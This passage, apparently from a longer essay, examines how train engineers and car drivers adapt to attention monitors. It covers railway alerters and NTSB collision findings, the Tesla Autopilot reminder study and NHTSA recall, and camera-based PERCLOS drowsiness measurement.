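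What the drivers were aware of is less clear. They knew they had a rhythm, and some preferred the foot pedal because it allowed a steadier one, so part of the habit was a choice. But there is no sign that they meant to learn to operate the pedal while half asleep, so "adaptation without intent" is a fair description. They may also not have noticed individual releases. An EEG can show that someone surfaced from sleep, but not whether they noticed the movement that followed.

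Designers can prevent drivers from satisfying a vigilance device by pressing at their own rhythm. On the Sifa 86, used by East Germany's railway, a light came on after a random interval of 40 to 50 seconds, or sooner if the train had covered a set distance, and the driver had to respond by pressing a button. According to Eisenbahnfreunde Berlin, presses made before the light came on had no effect. The railway reportedly introduced this version after serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep while something continued to activate the pedal. With enough practice, however, drivers might still come to respond to the light automatically.

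Current European rules take a different approach. According to Gandolfo, they require a device that warns the driver and then stops the train after a period of inactivity, which maintenance staff can set to between 5 and 60 seconds. Continuing a single action for more than 60 seconds also counts as inactivity, so holding a pedal down is not enough. The rules allow the device to count the use of other controls as activity, which could spare a driver who is busy shunting from an emergency stop for neglecting the pedal.

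## American locomotive alerters reset by sleepy engineers

The alerter, the vigilance device on American locomotives, has a timer that restarts whenever the engineer (the American term for a train driver) moves the throttle, sounds the horn or otherwise responds at the controls. If the timer runs out, a light and an alarm come on, and if the engineer still does nothing, the train brakes. Engineers who are busy driving therefore get few alarms and don't have to keep working a pedal. But after two fatal collisions at night, American investigators argued that engineers can move the controls, and so restart the timer, while asleep or close to it.

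### Two-thirds of a mile between alarms

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MHOTU-23 With BNSF Railway Company Train* (2006), about a crash at Macdona, Texas, gives the timing rule for one model of alerter. At speeds up to 20 mph, the alarm comes after two minutes without a control movement. Above 20 mph, the interval shortens as the train speeds up:

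- interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

Above 20 mph, the interval before the alarm, in seconds, is 2,400 divided by the train's speed in mph. At 45 mph (72 km/h), that is about 53 seconds. At any speed above 20 mph, the train covers two-thirds of a mile (about 1.1 kilometres) before the alarm.

Letting engineers travel a fixed distance without touching the controls protects a fast train less than a slow one. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a train at 60 mph needs about nine times as far to stop as a train at 20 mph. A shorter interval would detect sleeping engineers sooner, but it would also set off more alarms for engineers who were watching a long, straight track.

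### The collision at Sugar Valley

At 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train failed to stop at a signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and collided with another freight train. Three crew members died, but the engineer who missed the signal survived with minor injuries. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, the NTSB attributed the missed signal to the engineer being "asleep, distracted, or inattentive".

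The engineer testified that the alerter had gone off about midway through the siding and that he had reset it. The NTSB suspected that he had reset it again later. The alerter should have activated within about 60 seconds of his last recorded throttle movement, and the train, averaging 27 mph, would have travelled 2,376 feet in that time. The NTSB reasoned that if the collision happened at least that far past the point where he last moved the throttle, he must have responded to the alerter, since it had not stopped the train.

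This argument is weaker than it looks, because 2,376 feet is only the distance to the warning. The brakes come on only after the engineer fails to respond to it, and a freight train then takes time to slow down. The train could have reached the collision point without a second reset unless it had traveled much farther than that.

The NTSB explained how the engineer could have reset the alerter without being alert. It relied on an expert, Dr Tepas, who had said that sleeping people can tell sounds and lights apart and respond by reflex to familiar ones. The alerter's light began to flicker about 10 seconds before the alarm sounded, and in a dark cab it was bright enough to see through closed eyelids. The engineer knew the light well and knew how to respond to it, so it "may have triggered a simple response" without fully waking him. He might have touched the windscreen-wiper switch, for example,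 which would also have restarted the timer.

Nobody saw him touch the wiper switch, and the event recorder showed no input after the last throttle movement. The explanation requires that he reset the alerter a second time, that he was asleep when he did, and that the light alone prompted him. The last condition is also uncertain, since a sleeper in one of the Marburg recordings did not respond to the pedal's lamp and stirred only at the horn. The NTSB established more firmly that the alerter was very easy to reset. It urged the industry to study an alerter that required a cognitive response, one the engineer had to think about, and asked the FRA to work out what the best alerter would be like.

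### The collision at Macdona

Shortly after 5 a.m. on 28 June 2004, a Union Pacific freight train passed a stop signal at Macdona and struck the middle of another train pulling into a siding. The collision punctured a tank car, and escaping chlorine killed the conductor and two people in a nearby house.

The engineer had worked from 11:30 p.m. on Saturday until 11:30 a.m. on Sunday. He asked for 12 hours of undisturbed rest. During that time he napped on a sofa for part of the afternoon, but he also picked up his daughter from the airport, had dinner with his family and played cards with a friend. He went to bed between 11:00 and 11:30 p.m., and the railroad phoned at 12:38 a.m. to offer him a job starting at 2:45. According to the NTSB, he had spent about an hour and a half in bed in the 31 hours before the collision. The conductor, who should have been checking on the engineer, had slept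 until about 1 p.m. on Sunday but got at most a few more hours of sleep before the railroad called him that night. The conductor was probably asleep for much of the trip.

The event recorder logged the engineer's use of the controls:

| Time (a.m.) | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4:54:12 | 46 mph | The train passed a clear signal at Alamo Junction with the throttle in idle; on this stretch it also went over two road crossings without sounding its horn |
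| 4:55:17 | 37 mph | The engineer began braking, although no signal required it |
| 4:57:25 | 22 mph | The train passed a flashing yellow signal, which meant "be ready to stop at the second signal" |
| 4:59:35 | Rising | The engineer opened the throttle further |
| 5:00:55 | 46 mph | The train passed a steady yellow signal, which meant "be ready to stop at the next signal" |
| About 5:02:48 | 44 mph | The engineer finished sounding the horn three times |
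| 5:02:52 | 44 mph | He lowered the throttle by one notch, his last recorded action |
| 5:03:17 | 44 mph | The emergency brakes came on as the trains collided |

The NTSB thought the slowdown after Alamo Junction most likely followed a few microsleeps (episodes of sleep lasting several seconds) or perhaps a moment of confusion. When the engineer became alert again, he may not have remembered what the signal had shown, and slowed down to be safe. But he sped up after the flashing yellow signal. He passed the steady yellow at 46 mph, although the rules required him to slow to 30 mph at once. He said later that he would normally slow to about 10 mph there because a curve hid the next signal.

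About 30 seconds before the impact, the engineer passed the front of the other train and did not dim his headlight, although the rules required it. He had 7 seconds to brake after the stop signal came into view, but did not. The NTSB concluded that he had probably fallen into a deeper sleep around the time he passed the steady yellow signal. It described control movements and alerter resets as "highly practiced, nearly reflexive, motor responses", which take less mental effort than working out what a signal means.

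There is strong evidence that the engineer was inattentive, but weaker evidence that he was asleep. Somebody sounded the horn and adjusted the throttle within half a minute of the collision. An engineer who was very drowsy, or kept dozing off and waking, could have left the same record, and the cab had no video or voice recorder to show whether he was asleep. He remembered nothing between going to bed and the collision, but that doesn't show he was asleep at the controls, because he had also forgotten a conversation of about ten minutes in the yard before the trip.

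His small movements kept resetting the alerter. If he had stopped moving at the steady yellow signal, it would have sounded within about 52 seconds, at least a minute and a half before the collision. If he had then not responded, the brakes would have come on with roughly a mile to go. But he last moved a control 25 seconds before the collision, so the next alarm was not due until about 30 seconds after it. Investigators later tested the alerter and found that it worked as designed.

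Macdona is a doubtful case of adaptation to a monitor, because the engineer told a public hearing that he habitually sounded the horn three times as he left that curve, to warn anyone near the track. The habit kept the alerter from sounding, but he presumably would have done the same on a locomotive without one. A rhythm on a pedal is different, because the pedal has no use apart from the monitor. Both habits pose much the same problem for designers, because the more practised an engineer is at driving, the less a control movement indicates about attention.

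### Resets that no person made

In 2014 two Union Pacific freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two crew members. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* reports that the NTSB sent urgent recommendations to the FRA and three industry associations in 2015, after its crash investigators found that automated events on a train could restart the alerter's timer. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the alerters responded to these events "as if they had been human inputs".

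Automated resets could keep an alerter silent even if the engineer had died. This fault has nothing to do with learning or sleepiness, whereas at Macdona a person moved the controls, however drowsy he was. Automated resets are also easier to fix, at least in principle, because designers can stop the timer from responding to signals that the train itself generates. They can't exclude habitual movements in the same way, because a throttle sends the same signal whether or not the engineer is thinking about it.

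Given this finding, when an alerter stayed silent, investigators need to establish that someone reset it before concluding that a sleepy engineer did. The Macdona recorder logged throttle and horn movements that could account for the resets. The suspected second reset at Sugar Valley left no trace, so it is harder to attribute to the engineer, although nothing suggests that the alerter there had the fault investigators found in 2015.

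### A simulator test for habituation

The FRA also funded a study of whether engineers become less responsive to cab alarms, *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put nine experienced engineers in a full-size simulator for four to six hours each, treated the first session as a trial run and analysed the other eight.

The researchers used a standard test to tell habituation from tiredness. If people have merely got used to a repeated sound, an unfamiliar sound should restore their original response, whereas tired people should stay slow. The researchers played new tones at intervals along the route. They expected habituated engineers to respond to the alerter more slowly over time, then speed up after a new tone.

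Engineers took 3.52 seconds on average to answer the last alerter before a new tone and 3.75 seconds to answer the first one after it. If they had habituated to the old tone, they should have answered the new one faster, but they were slightly slower, and the difference was not statistically significant. Engineers always responded before the alerter triggered the brakes.

The researchers acknowledged that their test was weak. It had only eight engineers, who were driving an unfamiliar route under unfamiliar rules while strangers watched, and several said they were more attentive than at work. The experimenters' laptop also made up to 13 extra sounds per session, which the engineers could hear over the radio. Each sound could have interrupted any developing habituation.

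The simulator's alerter showed a silent five-second countdown before it made any sound, and the average response took 3.66 seconds. If the researchers timed responses from the start of the countdown, as their description implies, engineers usually pressed the button before any alarm sounded. The engineers also had 17.5 years of experience on average, so they could have habituated long before the study began, which a few hours in a simulator would not reveal.

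Even a larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about whether engineers reset alerters automatically. Automatic responses are quick, unlike habituated ones, so an engineer could press the button promptly throughout a session while paying either full attention or very little. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have had to check whether engineers noticed signals or hazards around the time they pressed the button.

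Ozdemir and colleagues summarise a 2004 study of a different cab warning, used on Italian railways. In it, Pasquini, Rizzo and Save investigated a driver's failure to stop at a signal after acknowledging a warning. Many experienced drivers rested a finger on the acknowledgement button, ready to silence the warning as soon as it sounded, and many pressed the button without looking at the display that explained the warning. Pasquini and colleagues blamed the warnings, which were typically uninformative and inaccurate. The drivers' quick responses showed little about whether they had understood the warning.

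### The alerter that would have required thought

The FRA started research on modifying existing alerters so that a dozing engineer could not reset them by reflex, and it approved money for a prototype. But the contractor withdrew, saying there was no market for such alerters because automatic systems for keeping trains apart were on the way. In August 1997 the FRA told the NTSB that it would spend nothing more on the idea and would instead work on those systems and on the causes of fatigue.

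The NTSB replied that automatic train separation would not be widespread enough to replace a better alerter for the foreseeable future, and marked the FRA's response as unacceptable. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1999), the NTSB went further and asked the FRA to require a cognitive alerter on every locomotive that used lines without automatic separation. The request followed a collision near Delia, Kansas, in which an engineer had probably fallen asleep in a cab with no alerter. The other train's horn may have woken him just enough to dim his headlight, but he did not brake. The NTSB thought an alerter might have woken him sooner.

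The Macdona collision supports the NTSB's forecast. In 2004 the line still had no automatic system to stop a train at a red signal, and the locomotive's alerter, made in December 2001, still reset whenever the engineer sounded the horn. But the FRA also had a point, because automatic separation stops a train whether or not the engineer is awake, so where it works it prevents this type of collision more reliably than any test of alertness.

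In *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers*, Dattel, Popkin and Pollard (2002) tested a cognitive alerter, which sets a simple thinking task, on only four university students. The students performed monitoring tasks for four or eight hours at a time. Each did one session by day and one by night, with the cognitive alerter in one and a conventional alerter in the other. With the cognitive alerter, students kept their eyes closed for less of the time during night sessions and reacted faster during day sessions.

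These results are encouraging, but each student worked only one night, with one of the alerters. The night-time comparison was therefore between different students, presumably two against two, and one naturally sleepy student could have produced the difference. There were also too few sessions to show whether the thinking task would become automatic after months of use, which is the main thing a railroad would need to know.

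A harder reset task would probably stay effective for longer, but would also take attention away from the track. According to the NTSB, engineers often tampered with earlier types of alerter because they were intrusive or got in the way of driving. Making an alerter harder to reset by reflex may therefore give engineers more reason to defeat it on purpose.

### Cameras in the cab

A camera can look for signs of sleep without requiring the engineer to do anything. In a simulator trial that Dunn and colleagues published in July 2026, nine passenger-train engineers drove a night trip with no station stops, about two hours in each direction. The researchers designed the trip to be monotonous, and several engineers said they had struggled to stay alert. A camera above the controls monitored all nine, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses.

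The camera tracked head position well for at least 85% of every trip, but lost track of engineers when they leaned back, stood up or moved around. People tend to do these things when they are fighting off sleep, so the camera was liable to fail when it was most needed. The longest period of poor tracking lasted almost four and a half minutes. The system also could not distinguish between losing sight of a face and the engineer collapsing. An ordinary alerter would stop the train if the engineer collapsed.

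The glasses moved with the engineer, but they were uncomfortable and easily slipped out of place. For nearly five minutes they detected neither of one wearer's pupils. In another case they recorded the eyes as closed for more than three minutes, but the researchers found from video that this was a tracking error. The glasses may also have made the camera less accurate, because they covered part of the face and gave off infrared light. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for use in real cabs. Several cameras would follow an engineer better than one, but they would cost more, and engineers might worry that managers would use the footage against them.

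Cameras and alerters fail in different situations, which is a reason to combine them. Aboukhalil (2006), in *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, simulated a system that combined an infrared eyelid monitor with an activity-based alerter. When the system sounded an alarm only if both devices detected a problem, false alarms fell by about a factor of ten, and the system missed only a few per cent more episodes of drowsiness. Aboukhalil also suggested requiring both devices to detect a problem above 25 mph but letting either one trigger the alarm at lower speeds.

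That rule would not have helped at Macdona. The train was travelling at 44 mph, and the engineer's throttle and horn movements kept restarting the alerter's timer, so the alarm would not have sounded even if the camera had detected that his eyes were closed. Letting either device trigger the alarm at every speed would avoid this, but engineers would then get the false alarms from both.

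## Tesla drivers and the steering-wheel reminder

The railway studies compared different drivers or reconstructed what one driver did before a crash. Cars allow a better test of how practice affects drivers, because researchers can lend one to a beginner and record every reminder from the first day. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with Tesla's Autopilot. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how 14 new users' behavior changed over a month.

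Autopilot slows the car behind other traffic and steers it to stay in the middle of the lane. The engineering body SAE International classes such systems as Level 2, or partial automation, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). The driver may have to take over at very short notice, but on a motorway can go a long time with nothing to do except watch.

### From a silent icon to a lockout

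In the 2020 Model 3, Autopilot used steering force as a proxy for attention, with a sensor that registered slight turns of the wheel. Resting a hand on the wheel without moving it did not count, but adjusting a dial on the wheel did. The car also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention.

If the car detected no response for a while, it started a sequence of warnings.

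| Stage | What the driver saw and heard | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message asking for a slight turning force, and a flashing blue light, all silent | Up to about 15 seconds |
| 2 | The icon in red, a faster flash and one short tone | Up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | Two short tones | Usually a few seconds, running straight into stage 4 |
| 4 | A large red icon and a continuous tone, while the car slowed down | Until the driver took over, with Autopilot then unavailable for the rest of the drive |

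The car sometimes moved through the stages faster than this, and three times in the study it went straight from the silent icon to the slowdown.

Manufacturers often begin with a mild alert to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking. But a silent icon doesn't help a driver who is looking elsewhere. In the Model 3, the icon appeared on a screen in the centre of the dashboard, so drivers had to look away from the road to read it. The alert reduced the share of time they spent looking at the road from 77% in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert to 56% during the alert, which lasted about three seconds. The share rose to 74% afterwards.

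These figures also mean that most drivers were watching the road when the reminder appeared. In 52% of the first-stage alerts where the video showed their hands, they already had at least one hand on the wheel. If the sensor was meant to detect drivers who had let go or looked away, it gave many false alarms.

### Fourteen drivers over four weeks

None of the 14 drivers had used partial automation before. They were 39 on average, and 12 were men. Each had half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the Tesla as their own for a month. Cameras recorded the driver, the screen and the road ahead. Annotators labelled the video frame by frame, from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after.

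Together the group drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. All but 72 ended at the silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
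| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

At 60 mph, the rates in the table amount to a first-stage alert about every 3.8 minutes in week 1 and every 3 minutes in week 4. Drivers became much better at ending alerts early. In week 1, about one alert in 22 went past the silent stage, compared with one in 124 in week 4.

Around first-stage alerts, the share of time that drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share they spent on things unrelated to driving, such as eating or using a phone, rose by 9 points, and so did the share they spent looking down or over their shoulder. But they spent 8 points less time looking at the car's screen, so it seems that they mostly switched from looking at one place inside the car to another, and watched the road about as much as before.

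The increase in hands-off time could be partly an artefact, because the researchers analysed only the seconds around alerts. If drivers learned to hold the wheel in a way that the sensor registered, their false alarms would disappear, and most of the remaining alerts would be ones they triggered by letting go. Hands-off time around alerts would then rise even if drivers let go no more often than before.

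A rough calculation from the table suggests that something like this happened, but that drivers also took both hands off the wheel more often. Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that began with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190.

### What became quicker

People took as long to put a hand on the wheel in week 4 as in week 1, although, according to the study's abstract, they "learned to respond quicker to alerts". The alert itself became about a third of a second shorter.

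The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The time to put a hand on the wheel covers only alerts that began with both hands off. The length of an alert covers every first-stage alert and runs until the car registers a response. A newcomer might touch the wheel, or already be holding it, and not realise that the sensor needed a firmer nudge. Perhaps drivers learned how hard to nudge the wheel rather than to react faster. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that alerts had stopped getting shorter by week 2.

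Over the month, drivers also held the wheel for less time after an alert. In 37% of the cases where the video showed their hands, they took both hands off again within ten seconds of the alert's end. By week 4 they did so 1.09 seconds sooner than in week 1, a large change given that the delay averaged only 1.6 seconds over the month. Many of these drivers held the wheel for little longer than it took to end the alert, although the reminder is meant to bring them back to the task for a while.

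### Do drivers have internal timers?

Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (Atwood, Guo and Blanco, 2019), for the finding that people can develop internal timers for when reminders will start, even after fairly brief exposure. Mueller and colleagues reasoned that these drivers might learn how long they could safely ignore the road before the car reached the stages they disliked. If so, drivers would disengage more often but for shorter periods, triggering more first-stage alerts but fewer escalated ones.

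First-stage alerts became more common, but this is weak evidence that drivers were timing the system. Someone who could time it accurately and wanted to avoid reminders could nudge the wheel just before the icon appeared, much as German train drivers release their pedal before the lamp lights, and first-stage alerts would then become rarer. A driver who had timed the escalation could have ignored the icon for more than ten seconds, but drivers typically responded after three seconds.

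A simpler explanation is that drivers stopped keeping track and used the blue light as their cue. This takes less effort than counting seconds, and it has almost no downside when the first warning is silent and has no consequences. Some drivers may also have had internal timers, but the study could not detect them because it analysed alerts, and a nudge made in time prevents the alert. Researchers could test for timers by lengthening the interval without telling drivers and checking whether they kept nudging on the old schedule.

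### Learning the reminder or trusting the car

People may also take their hands off the wheel because the car has steered well for three weeks. The study of 29 Volvo drivers compared the same people driving with and without automation, which the Tesla study did not. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) report that distraction and hands-free driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist increased over the month in two of the three groups and were high from the start in the third.

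IIHS explains that the groups used different software. The first group of ten people drove before any updates, the second group of ten drove after an update to the lane centring, and the third group of nine drove after a further update to the attention reminders. For the third group, the researchers recruited only people who did a lot of highway driving, where Pilot Assist works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this may be why their distraction appeared so early. Because the reminders and the type of driver changed together, and the group had only nine people, the study can't show whether the new reminders helped.

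IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a related study of ten Volvo drivers. After a month with Pilot Assist, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers calculated these figures after correcting errors in how they had coded the video.

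Neither Volvo study examined how drivers responded to individual reminders, so the results could reflect growing trust, boredom or adaptation to the monitor. Trust probably explains some of the change in the Teslas too, but not all of it. Drivers who only trusted the car more should have missed more reminders and triggered more escalated alerts. Instead, escalated alerts fell by almost two-thirds, which suggests that drivers had learned something about the reminders themselves. Giving randomly chosen beginners different reminder schedules in otherwise identical cars would better separate the effect of trust from the effect of this learning.

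### How much fourteen drivers can show

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the remaining four. The fall from nine lockouts in week 1 to one in week 4 therefore largely reflects one driver's behavior. The lockouts also may not all have been flagrant misuse. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of them, and in eight of those the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first warning appeared. Some drivers may have thought they were already doing what the car required.

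Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases two seconds after a lockout. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these drivers either missed or did not understand the lockout message.

The fleet also ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the study, and the researchers did not examine whether the updates affected behaviour. They could not separate learning to use Autopilot from getting used to an unfamiliar car.

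About a third of first-stage alerts and more than half of escalated ones had no usable data on where drivers were looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The results may therefore be less informative about driving at night, when drowsiness is a particular concern.

More importantly, nobody measured distraction over whole trips. Drivers might have been distracted for the same total time in week 4 as in week 1, but in shorter spells. Researchers could have checked this by sampling video at random moments as well as around alerts.

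The researchers observed only what drivers did and did not measure intent. Drivers knew what the reminder required because the message on the screen told them. IIHS writes that some people "used this skill" to keep doing distracting things, which makes it sound like a choice, but the video can't show whether a driver who waited for the blue light and then nudged the wheel had planned this or formed the habit without meaning to. The study is much better evidence that behaviour changed with exposure than that drivers were unaware of the change.

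### Can reminders teach better habits?

Mueller and colleagues are fairly hopeful about their results because, if drivers learn a system's rules within weeks, stronger safeguards could teach them safer habits. They argue that the slowdown and lockout deterred misuse, and suggest that cars might start warning earlier and escalate faster. Future systems could also adjust to how often a driver had recently triggered alerts and what the driver did once an alert ended. A driver who let go of the wheel a second after every alert would then get stricter treatment than one who kept hold of it.

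The study supports the claim that warnings can change behaviour quickly, but it is weaker evidence that drivers became more attentive. Alerts became shorter but more frequent, so drivers spent about as much time under a warning as before. Multiplying the average length of an alert by the number of alerts gives about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 in week 4.

Shorter lapses are probably safer, since the risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away. But, as IIHS points out, lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them do little good. Mueller said better safeguards were needed to ensure that the change in behaviour "actually translates to more attentive driving".

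About half of the first-stage alerts went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, and many of them were watching the road. If warnings escalated faster while the car still relied on steering force, these people would learn to wiggle the wheel more often. Designers would do better to find a closer proxy for attention before making the consequences stricter.

### Crashes by drivers who passed the check

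The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was ten seconds or more. Investigators could identify how drivers responded in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. According to NHTSA, these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for driver engagement.

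This is strong evidence that people could satisfy the steering-wheel monitor without being ready to act. Some of the drivers may have been looking straight at the hazard and expecting the car to brake, like those in the test-track experiments. Because NHTSA started from crashes, its analysis can't show how often inattentive drivers passed the check. It also doesn't report how long the drivers had used Autopilot, so it can't show whether practice made them worse.

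NHTSA thought Autopilot's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and the automatic steering switched off when a driver overcame the resistance. In competing systems that NHTSA tested, the lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed. A Tesla driver therefore had to turn the wheel hard enough for the sensor to detect, but not so hard that the automatic steering switched off.

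In 55 other crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Almost all of these cars crashed within five seconds. NHTSA does not say whether any of the drivers had been responding to a reminder.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

NHTSA had previously investigated Autopilot after a fatal collision with a lorry in May 2016. It closed that investigation without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had introduced a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

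Unlike the first, a second investigation, opened in August 2021, ended with Tesla recalling about 2.03 million cars in December 2023. The recall covered every model with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its recall filing that in some circumstances the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", although it said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers turned on the automatic steering or used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention could also lose access for longer than one trip. IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot probe intensifies* reports that a suspension follows three or five forced disengagements. This would have affected the driver with 12 lockouts but perhaps none of the other 13, since someone who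 answers every silent icon within three seconds never reaches a forced disengagement.

NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. In April 2024 it opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after identifying 20 crashes involving updated cars. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. The following month, NHTSA told Tesla in a letter that its preliminary tests had found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Those tests excluded the cabin camera, so they show only that the steering check was no stricter. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new attentiveness checks.

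NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the remedy by January 2026. Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach such a high rate, but it counts installations and doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

### Tesla's monitoring in late 2026

Teslas now track the driver's eyes and head as well as steering input, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. Tesla has changed its monitor a great deal since the month-long study, so the study's figures may not apply to current cars. The driver is still responsible at all times, even with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced system, because it remains at Level 2 (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). In November, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk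 says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed out that this applies even to the 93-year-old in a Tesla advertisement, and that the people who most need such a system may be least able to supervise it.

Some drivers don't supervise the driving system. In *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, Shepardson (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. One owner who sleeps while the system is running told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. That sounds more like trust in the car than adaptation to its monitor.

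The videos can't show how common this is, since people post what is unusual. They also don't show how many of these drivers passed the camera's checks out of habit, because some owners defeat the monitor on purpose.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a September letter that asked the transportation secretary what regulators would do. He also objected to a prompt that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. A driver who accepts must still watch for rare failures, which is hard even for someone fully awake, although a drowsy driver might well steer less safely than the car does.

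In Europe, the Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving. Popa reports that drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can turn the system on. This should help people who don't know the rules, but it is unlikely to prevent habits that develop later. The 14 drivers in the American study had 90 minutes of training, and their behaviour still changed within weeks.

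## Cameras that watch drivers' eyes

A steering sensor can't detect whether the person holding the wheel is watching the road or reading a phone, but a camera aimed at the driver's face often can, and Tesla and many other carmakers now use one. A camera check should also be harder to pass by habit, because a drowsy person struggles to keep their eyes open however much they have practised. But when researchers put such cameras in trucks for several months, drowsiness scores fell without any clear change in how much the drivers' eyes were closing.

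### How a camera measures drowsiness and gaze

The best-known measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. It reflects slow eyelid droops, not ordinary blinks. A PERCLOS of 12% over three minutes means the eyes were closed or nearly closed for about 22 seconds.

Mallis, Maislin and colleagues (2000), in *Biobehavioral Responses to Drowsy Driving Alarms and Alerting Stimuli*, explain why American researchers settled on PERCLOS. In an earlier laboratory study, volunteers stayed awake for 42 hours while researchers compared six ways of detecting drowsiness. Only PERCLOS, which people scored by hand from video, was highly accurate at predicting lapses on a reaction-time test. When averaged over one minute, it had a correlation of 0.76 with the length of the lapses, so it accounted for just over half of the variation.

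Engineers at the Carnegie Mellon Research Institute then automated the measure. The retina reflects about 90% of infrared light at a wavelength of 850 nanometres, but water in the eye absorbs much of the light at 950 nanometres. Two cameras view the face through the same opening, one at each wavelength. When a computer subtracts one image from the other, almost everything cancels out except two bright pupils. The computer measures the pupils' height ten times a second and counts the eyes as closed if it can't find them. This caused trouble later, because the pupils also disappear from view when a driver turns to check a mirror.

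To estimate where a driver is looking, a gaze monitor typically finds the face, works out the head's angle, and uses the pupils' position to project a line of sight. It assigns that line to a region, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the driver's lap, and starts a timer when the gaze leaves the road. Gaze warnings have to come within seconds because a car can hit something during one long glance away from the road. Drowsiness builds up more slowly, so a PERCLOS monitor can average over minutes to smooth out brief fluctuations.

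### Sixteen truck drivers after a night shift

Mallis and colleagues tested the automated system on 16 men from a Pittsburgh trucking company, all but one of whom regularly drove at night. The men came to a truck simulator straight from a night's work and drove 200 miles in about four hours, with a break of about 20 minutes in the middle. Each did this twice, once with feedback about his drowsiness and once without, and half had the feedback first. The camera recorded their eyes both times.

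The feedback had three levels:

- A gauge on the dashboard showed PERCLOS over the last minute and the last three minutes, in green, yellow and red lights.
- A double chime sounded when the three-minute score rose past 12%.
- If the score stayed high, the driver heard either a recorded voice telling him to take corrective action, or a buzzer accompanied by a puff of peppermint. The system waited two minutes at a score of 10%, but only 30 seconds at 25%.

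Feedback made the most difference in the second half of the trip, when drivers were sleepiest. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if feedback had no effect. For entries that mention the second half, *p* is the probability of such a result if feedback had the same effect in both halves.

| Measure | With feedback | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute PERCLOS | Lower, mainly in the second half | 0.09 |
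| Number of alarms and alerts | Fewer, mainly in the second half | 0.04 |
| Lane departures per minute | Fewer, mainly in the second half | 0.04 |
| Variation in lane position | Smaller | 0.08 |
| Changes of posture | More, mainly in the second half | 0.04 |
| Lapses on a reaction-time test | No clear difference | 0.22 |

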